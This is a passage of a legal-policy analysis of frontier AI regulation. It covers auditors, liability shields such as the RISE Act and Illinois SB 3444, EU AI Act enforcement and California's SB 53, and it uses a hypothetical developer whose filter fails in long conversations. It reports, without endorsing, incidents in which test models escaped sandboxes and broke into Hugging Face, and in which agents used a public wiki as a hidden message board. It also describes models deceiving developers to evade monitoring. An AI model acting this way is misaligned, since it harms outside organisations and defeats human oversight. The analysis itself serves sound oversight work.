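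Changing who pays evaluators would help. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to fund them from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organizations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. That problem would remain even if the evaluator were fully independent.

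These are good reasons to distrust a weak audit, but they give less support to unaudited disclosure, because a company that evaluates itself has a larger conflict of interest than any auditor it hires.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. SB 53's reporting rules did not cover the incident, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. On August 21, the company asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

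Both requests are for conduct duties, though monitoring would also turn up incidents that developers could then report.

The request surprised people because of OpenAI's record. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) says in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* is more cautious. It calls the new position a change of emphasis and notes that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom never named the bill.

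Some observers suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of extra staff and monitoring could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from newer rivals, though he added that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI itself had written in its 2025 letter that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

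In September, OpenAI's policy chief responded to the suspicion that the company supports safety rules to hold back smaller competitors. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that frontier safety rules should apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and not to startups. If California keeps its $500 million threshold, the suspicion is weak, because the rules would apply only to companies that can afford to comply. It would become stronger if the state later extended the duties to smaller developers. In either case, OpenAI's motives don't determine whether developers should monitor their models.

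California has since moved toward both verification and conduct duties, though mostly in form rather than in practice. Two laws that Newsom signed on September 9 set rules for who may audit AI systems. They don't require developers to get an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. Illinois does require one, and the companies that signed the White House Accord in September agreed to use external auditors.

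In November, state officials and a panel of outside experts recommended going much further. Under their plan, the state would set baseline safety standards and license the auditors, and it might also assign them to companies. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings, and officials could order an immediate halt to a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat, subject to court review. The plan would bind developers only if the legislature passed it.

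## Proposals to exchange disclosure for legal protection

A developer that publishes an unfavorable test result gives future claimants evidence to use against it. Some lawmakers would offset that risk by giving developers that publish what the law requires a defense against certain lawsuits. The amount of protection depends on the type of defense and which lawsuits it covers. American legislators have proposed several versions since 2025, and the one that became law gives developers very little protection.

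### Immunity, defenses and presumptions

Ana Reyes, a fictional hospital technician, catches a virus that a criminal made with L-3's help over a long conversation. She sues Larkfield for negligence. Larkfield had honestly published the 70% figure, and its framework promised only "appropriate safeguards". Without special legal protection for Larkfield, Reyes wins if she proves that a reasonable company would not have sold L-3 with that filter and that the sale led to her illness.

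*Immunity* would mean that Larkfield owes Reyes nothing, however careless it was, as long as it met the statute's conditions. A judge could dismiss the case early, and she might never see the company's internal messages.

With an *affirmative defense*, the case goes ahead. Even if Reyes proves carelessness, Larkfield wins if it proves that it met the conditions, such as publishing a complete card on time. Reyes can use the pretrial exchange of evidence to look for a test log that the card left out.

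A *rebuttable presumption* protects Larkfield least. Because Larkfield published its safety documentation, the court presumes it took reasonable care, and Reyes has to show otherwise. She could point to the 70% figure, or to a memo in which managers rejected a ten-message cap on conversations because customers would dislike it. If that evidence convinces the jury, Larkfield has to pay damages.

Immunity and affirmative defenses overlap in practice because a company claiming conditional immunity usually has to show that it met the conditions. The more facts those conditions involve, the harder it is to end a case early.

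### The RISE Act

In June 2025, U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act. The bill would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors its product makes while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or engineer, is using it to serve a client.

To qualify, the developer would have to publish two documents before deployment and keep them current. One is a model card covering training data sources, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. The other is a *model specification* containing the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including the system prompt (text the model receives before the user's question), any guiding document used in training, and the instructions for people who rate the model's answers. The developer could redact the specification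 only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failure modes.

No agency would check the documents, so a court would probably examine them only after somebody sued. The card would have to be consistent with industry standards and at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so a card with little detail might qualify if every developer published similar ones. Negligence law is stricter because it can find a whole industry's practice inadequate. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a court held a tugboat owner liable for not having working radios, even though they were not yet standard in the industry.

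The developer would lose its immunity if it committed reckless or willful misconduct. It would have 30 days to update its documents after deploying a new version or discovering a material failure. If it missed the deadline, it would lose protection only for later harm that the missing update caused. For example, if Larkfield discovered a dangerous dosage error on March 1 and the error harmed patients on March 20, Larkfield could still be immune, unless its silence was reckless.

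The RISE Act would override state-law claims within its scope, but not claims of fraud or knowing misrepresentation, or claims about use outside professional services. Reyes could still sue, because the criminal who used L-3 was not a professional serving a client. Most of the weapons and cyberattack risks in safety frameworks also involve use outside professional services.

Within its scope, though, the immunity is broad. If a doctor relies on a wrong dosage from L-3, the patient can sue the doctor but not Larkfield. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, 2025) defends this result by saying that professionals have a duty to verify the system's output, and denies that the bill creates "blanket immunity".

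That is a reasonable answer if Larkfield's documentation warned the doctor about the problem. But if the doctor used L-3 as documented and checked it sensibly, the doctor may not have been careless, and the patient could be left with nobody to sue. The bill also does not limit the immunity to claims by clients. If an engineer used L-3 to design a footbridge and it collapsed, an injured pedestrian who had never hired the engineer or seen a model card apparently could not sue Larkfield.

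The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*. Its intended effective date, December 1, 2025, had passed. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Illinois SB 3444

An Illinois bill would protect developers from claims over the disasters that the RISE Act mostly leaves out. Democratic State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026, and OpenAI supported it, as PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reported.

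Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would shield a developer from liability for a "critical harm" that its frontier model caused or materially enabled. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from something the model did without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

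The developer would have to meet these conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety and security protocol, and followed it before releasing the model.
- It published a transparency report at release, summarizing its test results and what it did about the risks.

The protocol need only contain a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing, risk thresholds and cybersecurity. It must state whether the developer will use outside assessors, but the developer doesn't have to use them. The developer can redact trade secrets and proprietary information without explaining why, whereas the RISE Act would require an explanation. To receive the bill's legal protection, the developer must have followed the protocol before release, but the protection doesn't depend on following it afterward.

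Nobody would have to check the documents. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. The agency would not have to be satisfied with the results, so Larkfield would still qualify if the agency tested L-3 and confirmed the 70% figure. Another clause would treat a developer as compliant if it complied with a substantially similar law in another state, so complying with California's SB 53 might be enough.

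Larkfield would lose the shield if its protocol had promised a 95% filter, because releasing L-3 would have broken that promise. It promised only "appropriate safeguards", so it would probably keep the shield unless the release was reckless. Recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a serious risk, and the published 70% figure is good evidence that Larkfield knew about the risk. Publishing the figure could therefore help Larkfield qualify for the shield but also help a claimant defeat it. Recklessness would be harder to prove against a developer that had never tested long conversations, so a bill meant to reward disclosure could discourage testing.

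A developer might also keep the protection if its report is misleading. If Larkfield reported the 97% figure and left out long conversations, a court would have to decide whether that still counted as a "summary" of its results. SB 3444 expressly prohibits material omissions only in the certificate that a developer files with the state attorney general after making a federal testing agreement.

The threshold of 100 victims is also odd, because Reyes's right to compensation would depend on how many other people got sick, and Larkfield would be safer from lawsuits after a larger disaster. If L-3's virus seriously injured 60 people and did little property damage, she could sue Larkfield in the ordinary way, but if it injured 100, the shield could bar her claim.

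The state Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that Illinois enacted a different law, SB 315, which has no private right of action. Reyes therefore can't sue under SB 315, but the lack of a private right of action isn't a liability shield, because it doesn't by itself prevent an ordinary negligence claim.

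### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

An early version of California's SB 813, by state Senator Jerry McNerney, would have rewarded certification rather than publication. Private bodies would have certified AI systems, and developers of certified models would have gained a legal presumption in civil lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Someone outside Larkfield would therefore have had to examine L-3 before the company benefited, which is better for the public than immunity for an unchecked document. But much would have depended on the certifier's judgment and its independence from the companies it certified.

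The text of SB 813 that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, does not include the presumption (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the signed law, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed one of the state's identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have treated a developer's safety protocol in much the same way.

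In Reyes's lawsuit, Larkfield could tell the jury that it had commissioned such an audit. Reyes could reply that the auditor never tested long conversations, or that the auditor found the gap and Larkfield ignored it. The jury would decide how much the audit mattered, as it probably would have without the new law. The law also gives developers a small, separate protection, since failing to meet one of its standards does not create liability on its own.

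SB 813 doesn't bar any claims, so developers have no legal protection to lose. The law also doesn't require them to publish anything. Its disclosure duties apply to designated auditors, called *independent verification organizations*, which must report each year on their methods and on changes in their funding. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set rules for designating these auditors and procedures for suspending or removing them over problems such as conflicts of interest or material misrepresentations. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, as CIO Dive reported.

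### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could also protect developers indirectly, by displacing state law. The main federal bill on frontier safety is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026.

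Frontier developers would have to publish a transparency report with each new model. Larger ones would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need continuing assessments from a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

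The bill gives immunity to licensed verifiers, not to developers. A verifier could be sued over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed only if it had committed willful misconduct. Even then, the plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence. Only people who suffered serious physical injury, or representatives of those injured or killed, could sue, so a business that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not.

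Legal protection would ease auditors' fear of lawsuits, but it would also remove one of the main penalties for a careless assessment. The government could still revoke a verifier's license.

The bill's preemption clause would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office said the bill would federalize the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers.

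Reyes's negligence claim would probably survive, because negligence law applies to everyone. A failure-to-warn claim is less certain. Larkfield could argue that a verdict holding it liable for publishing too little about its tests would amount to a new state rule on risk transparency. Reyes would answer that the duty to warn also applies to everyone. The strength of that answer depends on how courts read preemption clauses.

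In June, Obernolte and Trahan released an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended for three years state laws on how developers build models. More than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove this preemption (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

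On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a rewritten FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. The full text was still unavailable at the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which improves the prospects of her version. A federal floor would let California demand more from Larkfield, but it wouldn't determine what Larkfield owes Reyes.

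### Certainty and candor

Supporters of legal protection and of a single national standard often appeal to certainty. The RISE Act's findings state that unclear liability discourages professionals from adopting AI. Rep. Jay Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road" when he announced the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that most of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence for protecting developers from injury claims.

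The shields would also provide less certainty than they seem to. Both the RISE Act and SB 3444 make an exception for recklessness, which depends on what people at the company knew. After a disaster, claimants would almost certainly allege recklessness, and Larkfield might spend years handing over internal messages before a court decided whether the shield applied.

The better argument for immunity is that it would encourage candor, since a developer could publish the 70% figure with less legal risk. But SB 53 and similar laws already require developers to publish much of this material, so a shield would often reward them for obeying existing law. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that the state bills that succeeded were modest ones that "mirror industrial practice". Immunity for publishing those same documents would therefore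 reward developers for much of what they already do, and a company with careful documentation could qualify even if its filter worked badly.

A narrower rule could encourage candor with less harm to injured people. Courts could stop claimants from using a published safety result to prove negligence but let them prove it in other ways. Similarly, claimants in American courts generally can't prove negligence by showing that a company fixed a product after the accident. Reyes would lose some useful evidence but keep her claim. None of these bills takes that approach.

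An injured person who can't sue also needs some other source of compensation. The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of willful misconduct from the federal law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and drugs from lawsuits. That law provides a compensation program for people seriously injured by those products. The FRONTIER Act has no such program for people who can't sue a verifier, and neither the RISE Act nor SB 3444 has one for people who can't sue a developer.

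OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether compliance should limit liability. OpenAI backed SB 3444, under which a developer could avoid paying for a catastrophe even if it had not taken reasonable care. In its 2026 federal proposal, Anthropic rejected legal protection based on compliance alone.

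## European law and the limits of documentation

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce the risks they document, and it lets the regulator pull a model from the market even if the documentation is complete. The Act's text therefore supports the view that disclosures should be checked and acted on. But the regulator gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, and by early December it had asked many questions but apparently decided nothing.

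The Act became law in 2024. Its term for companies like Larkfield is *providers* of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission, the EU's executive branch, supervises them through its AI Office. The providers' duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

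### Documenting a model and reducing its risks

Article 53 applies to nearly every provider, with some exceptions for open-source models. A provider must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Annex XI lists what the technical documentation must contain, including the model's architecture, number of parameters, training process, data and energy use. The provider keeps this documentation and gives it to the AI Office on request.

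The disclosure view is nearly right for a provider that has only the Article 53 duties. Apart from the copyright policy, these duties mostly require accurate records and information, and they don't require the provider to make its model safer.

Article 55 adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's list of such risks includes weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

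Suppose L-3 meets the threshold for systemic risk. Larkfield must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and mitigate its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The documentation required by Annex XI must also cover test strategies and results.

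Article 55 requires disclosure through incident reporting, but it also regulates conduct by requiring mitigation and cybersecurity. Larkfield could therefore keep a perfect Annex XI file that includes the 70% figure and still breach Article 55 by doing too little about the gap.

Article 55 doesn't specify a tolerable level of risk, so it is unclear how much a developer must do. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave a strict reading on December 1, saying that providers may not go on developing, marketing or using a model if its systemic risk is not acceptable (Infostart, *Megállapodtak a tagállamok a mobil műholdas szolgáltatásokról szóló rendelet általános megközelítéséről*, 2026). Article 55 isn't that blunt, and her wording is closer to the Code of Practice, which also contains most of the practical detail.

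### Larkfield files a Model Report

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Signing is voluntary. The transparency chapter includes a form for the Article 53 documentation, and another chapter covers copyright. The safety and security chapter, which is for models with systemic risk, contains the commitment to write a Model Report.

Suppose Larkfield has signed the Code and plans to release L-3 in the EU on March 1, 2027. Before the release, it needs a safety framework that defines measurable levels of risk and describes, at least in outline, the safeguards each level calls for. A bare promise of "appropriate safeguards" probably wouldn't be enough, so the Code makes it harder for a company to escape its duties by promising little.

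The Model Report on L-3 would then include:

- A description of the model's architecture, capabilities, training and expected uses, and of how Larkfield intends it to behave.
- The risks Larkfield identified and its test results, including the 31% virology score and both filter figures. For each relevant test, it must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.
- The safeguards and security measures, with their limitations.
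- Any available reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why Larkfield used none.
- Larkfield's reasons for going ahead.

The samples let officials do some checking themselves. If the filter misses 30% of dangerous long conversations, an official who reads five random ones has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of seeing at least one failure, even if Larkfield's summary is vague. But the samples come only from tests that the company reports, so they would not reveal a test it left out.

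The reasons for going ahead are the hardest part for Larkfield to write. It must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it made the decision. Larkfield might argue that few criminals would persist through a long conversation, or that L-3 adds little to what they could find in a textbook. It would need evidence for either claim, and the virology score counts against the textbook argument.

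If Larkfield has no convincing argument, admitting that is not enough. A signatory commits to proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures to make them acceptable, such as adding safeguards or holding the model back. However, Larkfield makes this determination itself, using criteria it wrote.

The AI Office must have the report by the time L-3 goes on the market. Larkfield can take up to 15 business days longer, until March 22, if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and Larkfield promptly sends an interim report explaining why it is going ahead. Europeans could then be using L-3 for three weeks before officials saw the full test results. Even when the report is on time, Larkfield doesn't need the Office to approve it before releasing L-3, so on release day the Office mostly just receives documents, and any checking comes later.

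Larkfield must update the report if it has reason to believe that its justification no longer holds, for example because of a serious incident or a new way to draw more capability out of the model. If giving L-3 a longer memory would undermine the original justification, Larkfield must redo the assessment before customers get the feature. It must share an update with the Office within five business days of confirming it. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

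The Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Larkfield has to publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but can leave out anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Larkfield could perhaps give officials the 70% figure and tell the public only that the filter "performs less well in extended conversations". California's SB 53, by contrast, relies mainly on what companies publish.

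### What signing the Code establishes

A company that signs the Code has chosen it as its way of showing compliance, but signing doesn't establish that the company complies. The Code states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with Articles 53 and 55.

The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, which is more predictable for them than arguing over the wording of Article 55. It must also take their commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign, such as Meta, which refused in 2025, must show that it complies in some other adequate way. The Commission has warned that these companies may receive more requests for information.

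The difference matters for outside testing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. But Article 55 doesn't mention outside experts, and one of the Act's introductory recitals allows internal or external testing. The Code has a firmer requirement, with exceptions. A company that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that tests by its own staff are enough, an argument that would be much harder for a signatory to make.

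The Act offers stronger legal protection through *harmonised standards*, technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the Commission has published the reference to the first harmonised standard under the Act. That standard concerns quality management for high-risk AI systems, a different category of product, so it doesn't help L-3.

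A future standard for Article 55 would be the closest the Act comes to the proposal that disclosure should earn legal protection. But Larkfield would earn the presumption of conformity by following the standard, so publishing the 70% figure would help only if the standard required it. The presumption also would not by itself defeat an injured person's claim under other law, such as the EU Product Liability Directive.

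### What the Commission can do with the documents

| Article | Power | What the Commission could do about L-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and any further information it needs to assess compliance | Ask for the logs of the long-conversation test |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with its own staff or independent experts | Run its own long conversations with L-3 |
| 93 | Require compliance, mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Tell Larkfield to close the gap or take L-3 off the EU market |
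| 101 | Impose fines | Fine Larkfield for the gap, a misleading answer or a refusal to give access |

A request under Article 91 must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and must warn the provider about fines for bad answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, so complete documents don't protect Larkfield from an evaluation, and an honest 70% figure might prompt one.

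The Commission can require mitigation under Article 93 only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The quality of the provider's documentation is not part of that test. The Commission would usually talk with the provider before ordering anything. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the provider can offer commitments at this stage and that the Commission can make them binding. Larkfield might offer to cap conversations at ten messages, and if the Commission accepted, the case could end without a fine.

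The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larkfield has a turnover of €20 billion, its maximum fine is €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it weighs the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

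The same maximum fine applies to breaching Article 55, refusing access for an evaluation, failing to comply with an Article 93 measure, or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a request. If Larkfield answers a request with the 97% figure and leaves out long conversations, it risks a fine of up to €600 million for the answer alone. Reporting the 70% figure honestly would remove that risk, but Larkfield could still be fined up to the same amount for failing to mitigate.

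Because the Act sets the same maximum fine for concealing a gap as for the gap itself, it doesn't guarantee that concealment will cost a company more, as the candor argument would require. The Commission could still fine concealment more heavily, for example by treating a deliberate omission as far more serious than a gap the company reported.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq to August 29. One set went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the Office.

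Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU law, a company can often decline a simple request without penalty, although it can be fined for a false answer. But Mondaq describes requests to model providers as binding, with fines for ignoring them, so a company would be unwise to rely on the title.

In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen points out that the date matters, because OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. If the episode counted as a serious incident, a late report could breach Article 55 however thorough it was. Regnier also said that incident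 reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take.

The next requests concerned incidents in which agents broke into other organizations' systems during tests, including the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) repeats this account without independently verifying it.

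If the account is right, the Office has already told two developers that their disclosure fell short. That would show that the Office, not the company, decides how much information is enough. But because the Office objected that the documents were incomplete, we still wouldn't know whether a complete disclosure can fall short.

On November 6, the Commission sent both companies more questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a report that the questions covered the number of incidents, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Virkkunen told ECO and other outlets that the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies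 sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. In those cases, a duty to monitor the agents would help more than another request for documents.

The companies may also have a good defense. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover the incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagreed. The official said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market.

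The official's position makes sense as policy, since an escaped agent does the same damage whether or not its model is on sale, but the Act's text gives it less support. The Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape fits that definition badly. The Commission's best textual argument is that Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. A developer would also find it harder to invoke the exemption for a model that was already on the market when it escaped.

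Checking developers' claims will take more people than the Commission has. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It gets some help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which has access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and is testing both, according to Cornelißen. Experts on the Commission's scientific panel also held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on October 9. The Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on what providers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may be its best chance of finding a test that a company ran but left out of its documentation.

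Critics still think the system relies too heavily on trust. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, such as those about test results and computing power. They also wanted the Commission to follow up its requests with its other powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

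As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have opened an Article 92 evaluation, ordered a measure under Article 93 or fined a provider under Article 101. That isn't surprising after four months of enforcement, and Virkkunen has said that information requests always come first.

### A ruling that would settle the question

Suppose Larkfield sends the AI Office a complete and accurate Model Report on time. In it, Larkfield clearly states the 70% figure and argues in detail that the risk is acceptable. The Office then evaluates L-3, and its experts get dangerous help from the model in long conversations. The Commission accepts that the documents were in order but fines Larkfield under Article 101 for failing to mitigate the risk. If the EU's General Court upheld the fine, and the Court of Justice agreed on any appeal, it would be clear that a developer can submit a complete Model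 Report and still breach its legal duties.

The text supports that outcome. Article 55 makes mitigation a separate duty from evaluation and reporting, and nothing in the Act makes a good report a defense. Larkfield's best argument would be that the law never set a level of acceptable risk, so the Commission may not punish a company that chose a reasonable level and kept to it. If a court accepted this argument, European law would move much closer to the disclosure view, because a provider with a complete report and defensible criteria would be fairly safe from fines.

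Other decisions would be less informative. A fine for a late or misleading document would only confirm that providers must submit accurate documents on time. An order to close the gap, without a finding of breach, would show that L-3 can fail the review but not that Larkfield had broken the law by releasing it. The OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries may never resolve the question, because a court could decide them on whether the Act covers testing. If the AI Office read Larkfield's report and did nothing, its inaction would be hard to interpret, because it might have found the risk acceptable or had no staff available to test the model.

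## American state laws built on publication

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that require frontier developers to write their own safety rules, publish them and follow them. EU law makes reducing risk a duty in itself, whereas these laws mostly require a company to do what it said it would do. Complete disclosure therefore satisfies more of a developer's duties in California than in Europe, but not all of them, because a company can publish everything and still break its own rules.

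### Who SB 53 covers and what they disclose

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a *frontier model* as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. The more demanding duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

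The law is about *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes a model that could only harm people one at a time, even if it harmed thousands in total.

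SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside testers, and the risks of using its models internally. The law doesn't say where the thresholds should be or how well the safeguards must work.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Smaller developers need to include only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took under their framework.

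A "substantially modified" model also needs a new report, but each developer describes in its own framework how it decides when a model has changed that much, so it has some control over when this duty arises. Gallagher gives a possible example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project. In February 2026, Google released an update to the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson said the update ran on the older model, so the existing safety evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further evaluations. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, though Google's statements don't confirm this.

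SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for a model that only the company's own staff use. Instead, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office must restrict access to these summaries, and the public can't get them through a records request. The law requires the office to review developers' incident reports, but not these summaries.

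Developers must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition applies only after someone has been physically harmed or a catastrophe has occurred. The exception is when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. A break-in that injures nobody does not easily fit this definition. The Next Web reported that the July attack on Hugging Face and the similar breakouts that Anthropic and Meta disclosed days later all fell outside the law.

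Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. Larkfield could probably redact the prompts that defeat its filter. Redacting the 70% figure would be harder to justify, but since the law requires only a "summary" of the results, Larkfield might try to leave the figure out. Whether that is legal would depend on the ban on misleading statements.

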